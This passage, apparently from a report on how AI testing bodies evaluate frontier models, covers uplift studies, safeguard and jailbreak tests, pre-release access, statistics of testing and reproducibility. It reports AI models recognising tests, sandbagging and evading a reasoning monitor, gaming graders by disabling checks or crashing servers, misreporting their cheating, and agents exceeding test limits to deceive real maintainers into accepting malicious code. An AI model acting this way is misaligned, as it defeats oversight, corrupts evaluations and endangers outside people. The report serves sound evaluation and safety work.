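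The main constraint on expert red-teaming is the time of people who are hard to hire. Two teams may also find different things, and one team's striking discovery doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use. Expert red-teaming therefore works well for finding the worst case but poorly for tracking change from one model to the next.

Testers need a human uplift study to measure how much a model helps real people. In such a study, one group uses the model and another uses only internet search. The UK institute planned studies of this kind on how AI helps less skilled people with cyber tasks, and it studies persuasion mainly through experiments with human participants.

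Uplift studies are expensive because they need many people. If *p*₀ is the success rate without the model and *p*₁ the rate with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the rates from the cyberattack example earlier, 5% and 20%, a study needs about 73 people per group. If the model raises success only from 5% to 10%, it needs about 430. At a day per participant, even the smaller study takes nearly 150 days of people's time before anyone grades the work. And the participants are volunteers, not criminals, whose motivation and persistence may be quite different. For obvious reasons they also can't carry out a real attack, so the study has to use a harmless substitute.

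Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections stop people from using its abilities for harm. For one test, the UK institute wrote requests for technical help with crimes, including one about hiding embezzlement from auditors, and reworded or repeated them to make a large set. A judge model sorted the replies into substantial help, unsubstantial help and refusals. The institute acknowledged that the test covered only text and single exchanges, and measured only whether the model complied. A persistent user who argues with the model might get much more help.

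Models can look less safe when the attacks are more realistic. The UK institute's AgentHarm benchmark, published in 2025, showed that leading models often carried out malicious tasks as agents even without a jailbreak, and that simple jailbreak templates could break their safeguards without making them less capable. CAISI has an automated system that evolves its attacks and measures how much effort a successful one takes. NIST warns that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, so measuring effort is more informative than a pass or fail. Safeguard tests range from a cheap batch of ready-made requests to a long campaign by specialists. If the specialists find no way through, the developer learns only that they failed in the time they had.

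### Using cheap tests to place the costly ones

Starting with light tests, as INESIA advises, saves even more across a whole programme, because thorough tests take much more staff time. Suppose a testing body lists 40 abilities that might be dangerous. A light automated test takes half a day of staff time per ability, and a thorough one with agents and experts takes 30 days. Testing all 40 abilities thoroughly would take 1,200 days. Running all 40 light tests, then thoroughly testing the six abilities that show a signal, would take 200 days.

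The saving comes with a risk of missing dangerous abilities. If three of the 40 abilities are dangerous and each light test has an 80% chance of catching one, the chance of catching all three is only 51%. It is usually worth making the light tests more sensitive, even if they produce more false alarms. With a 95% chance per ability, the body catches all three 86% of the time. If that doubles the number of follow-ups to twelve, the total is 380 days, still less than a third of the time needed to test everything thoroughly.

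The body should also run thorough tests on a few randomly chosen abilities that passed the light test. Otherwise it won't know how often its light tests miss something. The Network's guide similarly describes automated tests as useful for screening, alongside periodic human review. Testers can also vary their effort within a single test. Optstop, a tool that the UK institute released in 2026, runs trials only until each estimate is precise or stable enough.

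A bigger problem is that some risks have no cheap automated test. Testing a model with a set of questions can't show whether people come to depend too much on a chatbot, or what happens to a market when many AI agents trade in it at once. A body that goes deeper only where an automated test shows a signal will miss these risks. It needs to set aside part of its budget from the start for surveys, field studies and data on how people use AI. The UK institute plans to do this kind of work on the effects of widespread adoption.

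### Testing the model or the whole application

A model is usually only one part of the system people use. A bank's chatbot might combine a language model with the bank's documents, a filter on what customers can ask, and a tool that moves money. Singapore's AI Safety Institute explains in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026) that the same weakness can take different forms in different systems. A model that makes things up may invent a historical fact or, in a customer-service chatbot, a refund policy. If the chatbot can also issue refunds, it may issue the wrong one, or tell a customer that it has issued one when it hasn't.

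The Singapore institute advises evaluators to start by identifying what the system can do, how each feature could fail, and what would happen if the system's safeguards failed too. It then advises them to build a test environment that is close to the real one but isolated from live services, and to use the system as its users would, with the same filters, memory and tools. For the refund chatbot, that could mean testing with a copy of the payment system that contains fake accounts.

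Test cases should reflect the system's purpose. For a tool that writes medical notes, the institute prefers asking it to summarize conversations between clinicians and patients over giving it multiple-choice questions. It suggests first listing all the relevant topics and kinds of failure, then choosing cases from each, including harmless and malicious requests from different types of user.

Evaluators testing agents should score the steps as well as the outcome, and compare what the agent did with what it claims to have done. How strictly they score the steps depends on the system. If a bank requires an identity check before every refund, an agent that skips the check has failed even if it pays the right person. An open-ended research assistant may have many good ways to reach the same answer, and evaluators who required a fixed sequence of steps would mark some of them down.

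Where no general standard sets a pass mark, Singapore AISI suggests that developers fix and retest every failure that is unacceptable however well the system does otherwise. For other failures, it suggests that evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with similar products or with people doing the same job. When a system falls short, testing its parts separately can show whether a tool, a filter or the instructions to the model caused the problem.

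This is good advice for a company about to launch a product, but a government body can't test every product built on a popular model. Results from one deployment also don't transfer well to another, and the institute admits that they are hard to compare. A test of the whole system can also understate dangerous abilities, because its filters may hide what the model can do without them. That matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the filters. A testing body therefore needs to test the model itself for what it could do if misused, and a few typical systems for what the model is likely to do in ordinary use.

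Language affects both layers, and a translated test may still not suit another culture. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends balancing standard tests with ones adapted to local languages, norms and uses. Standard tests make countries' results comparable, while adapted ones are more likely to catch problems that matter locally. The UK institute's RealityTest checks, in five languages and by text and speech, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. To make the test realistic, the institute based it on how real users ask the question.

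### What the UK, US and EU bodies cover

The UK institute has the widest published range of the three. It prioritises risks that meet three criteria: they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI makes them worse, and a government-backed research body is best placed to deliver solutions. Its research agenda lists six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Its public overview of two years of tests covered a similar but shorter list, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

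CAISI covers a narrower range. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Besides its national security tests, it measures general abilities such as software engineering and mathematics, tests how secure agents are, and examines Chinese models. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes another team that studies AI in real workplaces, including how much it raises productivity.

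The EU AI Office buys much of its expertise from outside organisations. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for help assessing general-purpose models. Five of its six lots each cover one type of risk, including "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how technology and society interact. Technopolis Group announced its work on that lot in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the non-profit FAR.AI leads the group on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and its tasks include red-teaming and regular briefings for the Commission.

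| Subject | UK institute | CAISI | EU AI Office's tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, with radiological and nuclear |
| Loss of control over AI | Yes | Partly, through agent security | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | Yes | Only foreign influence through rivals' models | Yes |
| Fraud and other crime | Yes | Not listed | No separate lot |
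| Wider effects on society | Yes | Mainly productivity | Yes, as sociotechnical risks |
| Discrimination | Outside its focus | Not listed | Possibly, as a sociotechnical risk |

The table shows what each body has set out to cover, not how thoroughly. The whole EU tender is worth much less than one year of the UK institute's budget.

### Discrimination and the case for specialising

None of these programmes does much for someone who is denied a job interview because an AI tool ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. That is hard to reconcile with the joint statement, where the International Network of AI Safety Institutes asked for assessments connected to existing harms as well as potential ones. Discrimination is a well-known risk of AI in hiring. Singapore's institute lists biased recommendations among the common risks of AI systems and expects evaluators of a hiring tool to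 know the relevant fairness laws.

US policy has moved the other way. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. A part of NIST outside CAISI runs a programme on AI's positive and negative impacts. CAISI does measure one kind of bias, and has reported on how far models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

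The criticism fits the UK institute less well. Its researchers have studied whether chatbots misinform voters, whether the wording of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user, and how to prevent AI-generated images of child abuse. These are everyday harms, or close to it, though they don't include discrimination.

Testing bodies have good practical reasons to specialise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the UK institute should avoid overstretching its technical staff and focus where it can add unique value. They warned it against becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services, but the same reasoning applies to its choice of risks. CAISI has even less room to expand. The UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

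Some tests also need a government more than others. A university can test for discrimination by sending a chatbot a thousand CVs and comparing the rankings, but it would struggle to test safely and legally whether the chatbot can help someone make nerve agents. And since discrimination depends heavily on how an employer uses a model, it may seem better to leave that testing to employers and equality regulators.

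That last argument leaves out scale. Suppose a hiring tool puts forward 50% of one group of applicants and 48% of another, equally qualified group. By the formula for uplift studies, an employer would need about 9,800 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Most employers will never have that many, so they could easily fail to notice it. But if a million people from the second group apply through tools with the same bias, 20,000 of them miss out.

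A testing body could find such a gap much more easily by submitting pairs of identical CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. It could do so before release, when outsiders have no access and the developer can still fix the problem cheaply. So these bodies can reasonably spend most of their money on severe risks that few others can test, but they should still run a cheap screen for discrimination. If a government doesn't want its testing body to test for discrimination, it should give another public body the same early access.

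### Why a clean result never proves coverage

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer from a model and all of them fail. If the true failure rate of its safeguards is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

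After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 300 trials that is 1%, which allows up to 100,000 failures over ten million similar uses. The real rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show whether it is. If safeguards fail once in 10,000 uses, 300 trials will show no failures 97% of the time, and ten million uses will still produce about 1,000 failures. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the upper bound to ten failures in ten million uses.

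Even the 1% figure assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If testers write 30 requests and reword each one ten times, they have 300 trials but may learn little more than they would from 30. In the worst case, where all ten versions of each request produce the same outcome, the upper bound is about 10%. If a judge model misses one failure in five, the bound for 300 independent trials rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

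The calculation also covers only uses like the ones in the test, and real use differs. People hold long conversations, mix languages, upload strange files and connect the model to tools the testers never tried. Developers also change the software around the model.

The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In April 2026 the UK institute reported that an agent inside its test environment had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures, and worked out who one of its human operators was. The institute is concerned that a model could use such clues to underperform deliberately. It also wants to test for misbehaviour so rare that a small sample would miss it.

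Attackers increase the risk further because they deliberately look for ways past the safeguards. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then post the method online, and the people who copy it may succeed nearly every time.

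## Testing a model before its release

A pre-deployment evaluation raises all of these problems, usually under a deadline because the developer has a launch date in mind. The developer also controls access to the model and may still be changing it while outsiders test it. Much of what a testing body can learn therefore depends on the terms it gets before testing begins.

### The access agreement

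CAISI negotiates its terms with each company. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By the time of the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of leading models that were still unreleased.

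Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, but testers also need the ordinary version. In the earlier formula for added attacks, testing the former helps them estimate *p*₁, the success rate with the model's help, while testing the ordinary version helps them estimate *q*, the share of attempts that get through its safeguards.

The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which matters when the test questions are secret. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. But CAISI's announcement includes no minimum testing period and no requirement that companies wait for the results.

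The UK institute (AISI) has made similar arrangements. On the same day as CAISI, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards. It had already expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025.

### The version and the time allowed

Before a release, testers often work on a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during its development. In 2025, AISI used a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to study whether the model behaved as intended.

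Testers also need to know whether the developer will show them all of the model's reasoning, a summary or none of it. Most leading models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. Testers read it for signs that the model misunderstood a task, cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

Testers' access can vary a lot within a single launch, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows. OpenAI published this safety document on 3 September, the day it released the model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had a near-final version for three days and could see its reasoning on two of those days. During AISI's tests, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI told four private red-teaming organisations which stage of its safeguards had blocked an attack, an advantage ordinary users don't have.

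The time outside evaluators have had before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. In the US, Executive Order 14409 provides for a 30-day access period. AISI doesn't always publish how long it had to test a model. For Astra, it disclosed only that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis of how well people could monitor the model.

AISI also couldn't complete the part of that analysis in which Astra worked as an agent, but it did complete four simpler tests. In one, Astra solved competition maths problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra would succeed half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what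 it is doing, but AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

Testers can save time by preparing before they get access to a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice. Testers write, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report, in advance. Once they have access, they should compare a few early results with the developer's own scores, because a faulty set-up can make a model perform worse without any visible error. Developers make such mistakes too. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on its health tests 19 days after the release because it had misconfigured the original runs.

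### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the design and results of the UK government's cyber tests.

The first part used capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. AISI ran the model five times on each of the harder challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Tokens are fragments of text, often parts of words, and evaluators count them to measure how much computing an agent uses. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

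The second part was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It finished the attack in three of them and was the first model to finish it at all. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The simple formula for confidence intervals is unreliable with so few attempts, and an exact calculation gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. Narrowing that interval would take many more attempts, and ten can already use a billion tokens. For many decisions the exact rate matters little, because an attacker can try again. Even at 7% per attempt, five attempts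 give about a 30% chance of at least one success.

The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. The model failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

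### Why a short test can understate ability

Weak prompts and missing tools are the simplest reasons for a low score. The Network's guide suggests starting with two to five tasks and reading the model's attempts. Testers then adjust the instructions, format and reasoning effort on a larger set of tasks, separate from those used for the final score. To check whether they have done enough, they can sort the failed runs by cause. If the model often misread the instructions, lacked a program it needed or gave the right answer in the wrong format, the score reflects the set-up more than the model's ability.

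Computing budgets can make an even bigger difference. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI later tested a range of budgets on several kinds of task in *More compute, more capability*. Agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

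The budget also changes the headline figure for a model's ability. AISI often reports an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from the extra computing. It made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

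Longer tasks need more tokens. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for risk. Extra attempts don't necessarily make up for a low limit. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt with 100 million, but on AISI's evidence none of the ten would reach the end.

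A larger computing budget doesn't always improve a model's score. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model reached its best score within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. Testers should plot the score against the budget and, if the curve is still rising at the largest budget they tried, report the score as a lower bound. They should also revisit old results as tokens get cheaper, since a criminal who can't afford an attack this year may be able to next year.

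A test can also be too easy to show how good a model is. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, so the Institute couldn't tell from this suite how long a task must be before the models start to fail. Testers need to build harder tasks before the next model arrives.

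Refusals lower scores as well. The best remedy is to test a version without safeguards, but testers should ask what the developer has removed, because switching off the filters around a model leaves in place any refusals it learned in training. OpenAI uses a simpler check on its biology tests and recalculates the score with every refusal counted as correct. This raised Astra's score from 56% to 63% on 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and from 41% to 45% on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI's warning levels for the two tests are 31% and 54%, so the refusals didn't affect whether Astra crossed them. If a warning level had fallen between a test's two scores, OpenAI would have needed a version that refused less.

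### When the model recognises the test

The hardest of these problems to check for is a model behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 51%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour from Astra, but did not count this as substantial evidence that the model was well behaved, because of these rates and the short testing period.

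Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. The experiment shows that a chain of thought with no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence that a low score reflects a model's true ability, though it does not show that Astra sandbags without being told to.

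Testers can remove clues that a model is being tested, such as the institute's name in a file path. They can also compare the model's results in runs where it mentions being tested with its results in other runs. A large difference is a warning sign, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The Network's guide describes measuring this unspoken recognition as an open research problem. A low score is therefore less trustworthy than a high one, at least when testers have ruled out cheating.

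### Cheating and leaked answers

Cheating raises a model's test scores. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe cheating that CAISI found in its old test records, and they distinguish two kinds. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that gives away the answer, such as an online walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. For example, some models disabled the checks in a coding test, and others crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

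CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a public set of cyber challenges, and in similarly small shares of the records from a well-known coding benchmark. The share was 4.8% on an internal CAISI test of known software flaws. These are minimum figures because the search may have missed some cases.

A few percentage points can change a decision. Suppose the model in the invented case solves 80 of its 150 tasks, or 53%, and the developer has agreed to limit access if the score reaches 50%. If 4.8% of its runs succeeded through cheating, about seven of the 80 successes are false. Removing them lowers the score to 49%, and under the rule that uses only the score, the developer can open the model to everyone. But the model might still have solved some of those seven tasks if cheating had been impossible, so testers should close the loophole and run them again.

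Testers also shouldn't simply delete cheating from the record, because some shortcuts are relevant to a risk assessment in their own right. A model that crashes a server when it was asked to find a particular flaw has failed the test, but a real company would still have lost its server.

CAISI has too many records for people to read them all, so it uses language models to review them for cheating. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each model gets a rubric with the known ways to cheat on the benchmark being reviewed, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and a category for anything else. AISI also uses a language model to look for cheating and checked it against cases that people had already found.

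AISI's figures look much higher because it counts attempts to cheat, including those that fail. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. All five models tested sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their chain of thought either. AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of the institute's knowledge, no cheating has inflated those results. This assurance covers only cheating that reviewers can recognise, and a short access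 period may not leave enough time for manual review.

Contamination can raise a score even when the model does not cheat. AISI warned that it could have inflated its estimate of the maths that Astra can do without written reasoning. Testers usually guard against contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private. They can then compare the model's scores on new and old questions of similar difficulty.

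### Keeping the model contained

A testing body that gives a model hacking tools and removes its safeguards has a duty to make sure the model doesn't harm anyone. AISI did not fully meet this duty in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

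AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the test, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the people who ran it, but one of them noticed the code and rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that several cases came close to causing it.

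Nine of the ten runs that went out of bounds involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. The tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them, and none broke out of its isolated machine.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but security staff noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. They were not monitoring the test itself. Once they understood what was happening, they stopped all the runs within about an hour.

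Poor instructions were partly to blame. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed, as OpenAI noted in its own account. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without breaking its limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

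AISI had already published a similar case a week before the discovery. A configuration error had made a cyber task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Both cases suggest that testers should confirm that a task is solvable before they give it to a persistent agent. Testers can't measure a model's ability with an impossible task, and such a task encourages the model to look for workarounds.

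AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also building monitors that can block actions during a test. The institute published a detailed account of the incident, which is valuable because other testers had been using similar settings.

Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability without public internet access, which is much safer but removes tools and information a real attacker would have. AISI went further in its pre-release tests of Astra's behaviour, using other language models to simulate the response to every action so that nothing Astra did could reach a real system. However, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. A reasonable compromise for many cyber tests is to put copies of the necessary tools on a closed network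 and block everything else.

### The report to the developer

The testers' report should let the developer reproduce each problem. For this reason, OpenAI asks its private red-teamers to submit the full record of an attack. For a capability test, the report should also list the model version, its safeguards, the tools and the computing budget, because changing any of these could have changed the score.

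Testers can learn more from a test by varying one condition, as AISI did in its simulated test of Astra. AISI based the test on recent cases in which models attacked public software projects. It gave Astra difficult cyber challenges and made internet access appear to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. A developer can learn from this comparison that clear instructions prevent most, but not all, of these attacks.

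The report should also include findings that make the result harder to interpret. AISI told OpenAI that it didn't know how far Astra's suspicions about the simulation had affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the target to be fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But AISI pointed out that other models had attacked real systems after mistaking them for fake ones.

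The developer may be the first to publish the results. OpenAI described these findings deep in a long document on Astra, which opens with a summary calling the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI published its own finding that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI drew on a wider set of tests. But anyone who read only OpenAI's summary would have formed a much more favourable view of the model than AISI's finding supports.

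### If the released version is different

A model can change considerably in a few weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview by mid-May 2026. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could easily be luck. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, and it exceeded a limit that AISI had reported only a month earlier.

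Which test results still apply depends on what the developer has changed since testing. If the developer has trained the model further, testers cannot assume that any of their results still hold, including those on refusals and intended behaviour. If the developer has changed only the filters, the results on underlying ability still hold, but the safeguard results are out of date. If CAISI has tested only a version without safeguards, it has no direct evidence of how well the public version resists misuse.

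The model can also stay the same while the product around it changes. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added information about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to its safety document. A three-day test of a model can't show how it will behave after weeks of continuous work with a user's accounts and files.

An access agreement can require the developer to tell the testing body about any change between the tested version and the released one. Testers can also check for changes themselves by rerunning a small set of private tasks on the public version on launch day, with the same settings and budget as before. A clear difference in scores would be a reason to repeat the full test, though a small set of tasks will miss subtle changes.

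## Running a test that others can reproduce

By the time someone questions a pre-release result, the testers may no longer have the model, either because their access has ended or because the developer has replaced the version they tested. How much anyone can check at that point depends on what the testers planned, saved and wrote down while they had it.

### Rerun, replication and corroboration

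People can reproduce a result in several ways, which offer different kinds of assurance:

- In a rerun, the same team repeats its own test. If the scores agree, the first was probably not a fluke, but a mistake in the set-up will affect both.
- In a replication, another team follows the same protocol with the same tasks. A matching score suggests that the first team wrote down everything that mattered. Any flaw in the tasks carries over.
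- In a corroboration, another team answers the same question with its own tasks and methods. Two different tests are less likely to share a flaw, so their agreement is the best evidence for a decision about release. If they disagree, it can be hard to find out why.

Testers can usually rerun their test while they have access to an unreleased model. Replication requires a second team with access to the same version, which only the developer can grant. This is feasible for AISI and CAISI, which both have agreements with some of the same companies. A second team could also corroborate the result with a different test, but it rarely has time to design one before the model launches.

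Once access ends, outsiders can't do any of these with the version that was tested. They can still regrade the saved answers, check the statistics and read the logs. They can also run the protocol on an older public model to see whether the files work and reproduce the recorded score. They can test the released model too, but a different score may only mean that the developer has changed it. An access agreement could require the developer to keep the tested version for a year and reopen access to it if someone disputes a finding.

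The EU's rules for companies cover reruns and replications but not corroboration. Appendix 3 of the EU code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is accurate within the test setting, and external validity if it is a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, techniques, code and conditions.

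A company can show reproducibility by having outsiders review or repeat its work, by securely giving the AI Office its data, code and documentation, or by using public tools and standards. The chapter lists these as examples joined by "and/or", so a company could probably comply without any outsider repeating its test. If the company gave the AI Office its materials, the office could still use them to repeat the test itself.

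The same appendix calls for evaluation teams, including external ones, to have enough computing power to rerun tests. It describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods, whereas Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives practical advice on the same three qualities, grouped by stage of work from design to documentation.

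### Writing the plan first

The main purpose of preregistration is to stop testers from choosing their method after seeing the results, though it also saves time during a short access period. In the earlier example with five tries per task, the same model scored from 16% to 83% depending on the scoring rule, so testers who chose the rule afterwards could pick one that supported the conclusion they wanted. The same problem arises when testers make many comparisons and report only the striking ones. With ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

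A good plan specifies the decision the test will inform, the tasks, the number of tries, the scoring rule, the computing budget and the judge model. It should also settle awkward cases in advance, such as whether a crashed run counts as a failure, how to score a refusal, and how many days the team may spend on tuning. Testers should still follow up unexpected findings, as long as they label that work as unplanned and, if they can, confirm the results on fresh tasks.

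A public plan for a test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. Testers can instead publish a hash of the plan, which is a short string that software computes from the file and that changes if anyone alters a single character. They can later show the plan to a trusted reviewer, who can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. Another testing body could also hold a sealed copy.

### Separating tuning from scoring

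Testers who tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score will overstate what the model can do. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whichever of 20 prompts the testers use. The scores will differ by chance, and the highest of the 20 will be about 87% on average. A second team that uses the winning prompt on new tasks will probably get about 80% and may think it made a mistake.

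The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. After the first few trial tasks, its guide suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning.

This split makes the score less precise. At a score near 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 tasks, but 16 points with 25. If a team holds back a quarter of a 100-task benchmark and a model scores near 80% on those 25 tasks, the team can't tell whether the model's true rate is 70% or 90%.

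The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than their share. With 2,000 questions, testers could tune on 100 and score on 1,900, which gives a margin of error of less than 2 points. Small agent benchmarks are a bigger problem. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a quarter of them is just ten. With so few tasks, testers could tune on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves. Every task then counts towards the result, and the team scores each one with settings it chose without using that task. This doubles the tuning work, and the score describes the team's tuning method more than any single prompt.

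### What to record

The Network's guide lists the details that testers should save alongside their logs. The next table gives the main ones, with an example of what could go wrong without each one.

| Detail | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A second team tests an updated model |
| Provider and how it runs the model | Another provider uses a compressed copy or accepts less text |
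| Commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test code | A later bug fix changes the score |
| Prompts, temperature and reasoning effort | A second team gets a weaker performance from the same model |
| Safeguards on or off | Readers mistake refusals for a lack of ability |
| Judge model, its prompt and its rubric | A stricter judge lowers the score |
| Purpose of each run | Someone counts a debugging run as a final result |

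Testers can easily overlook which provider is serving a model. Two companies can offer the same open-weight model under the same name even though one has rounded the model's weights to save memory. A testing body that runs the model itself can make similar mistakes, which is another reason to compare early results with published scores.

### Why results vary at temperature zero

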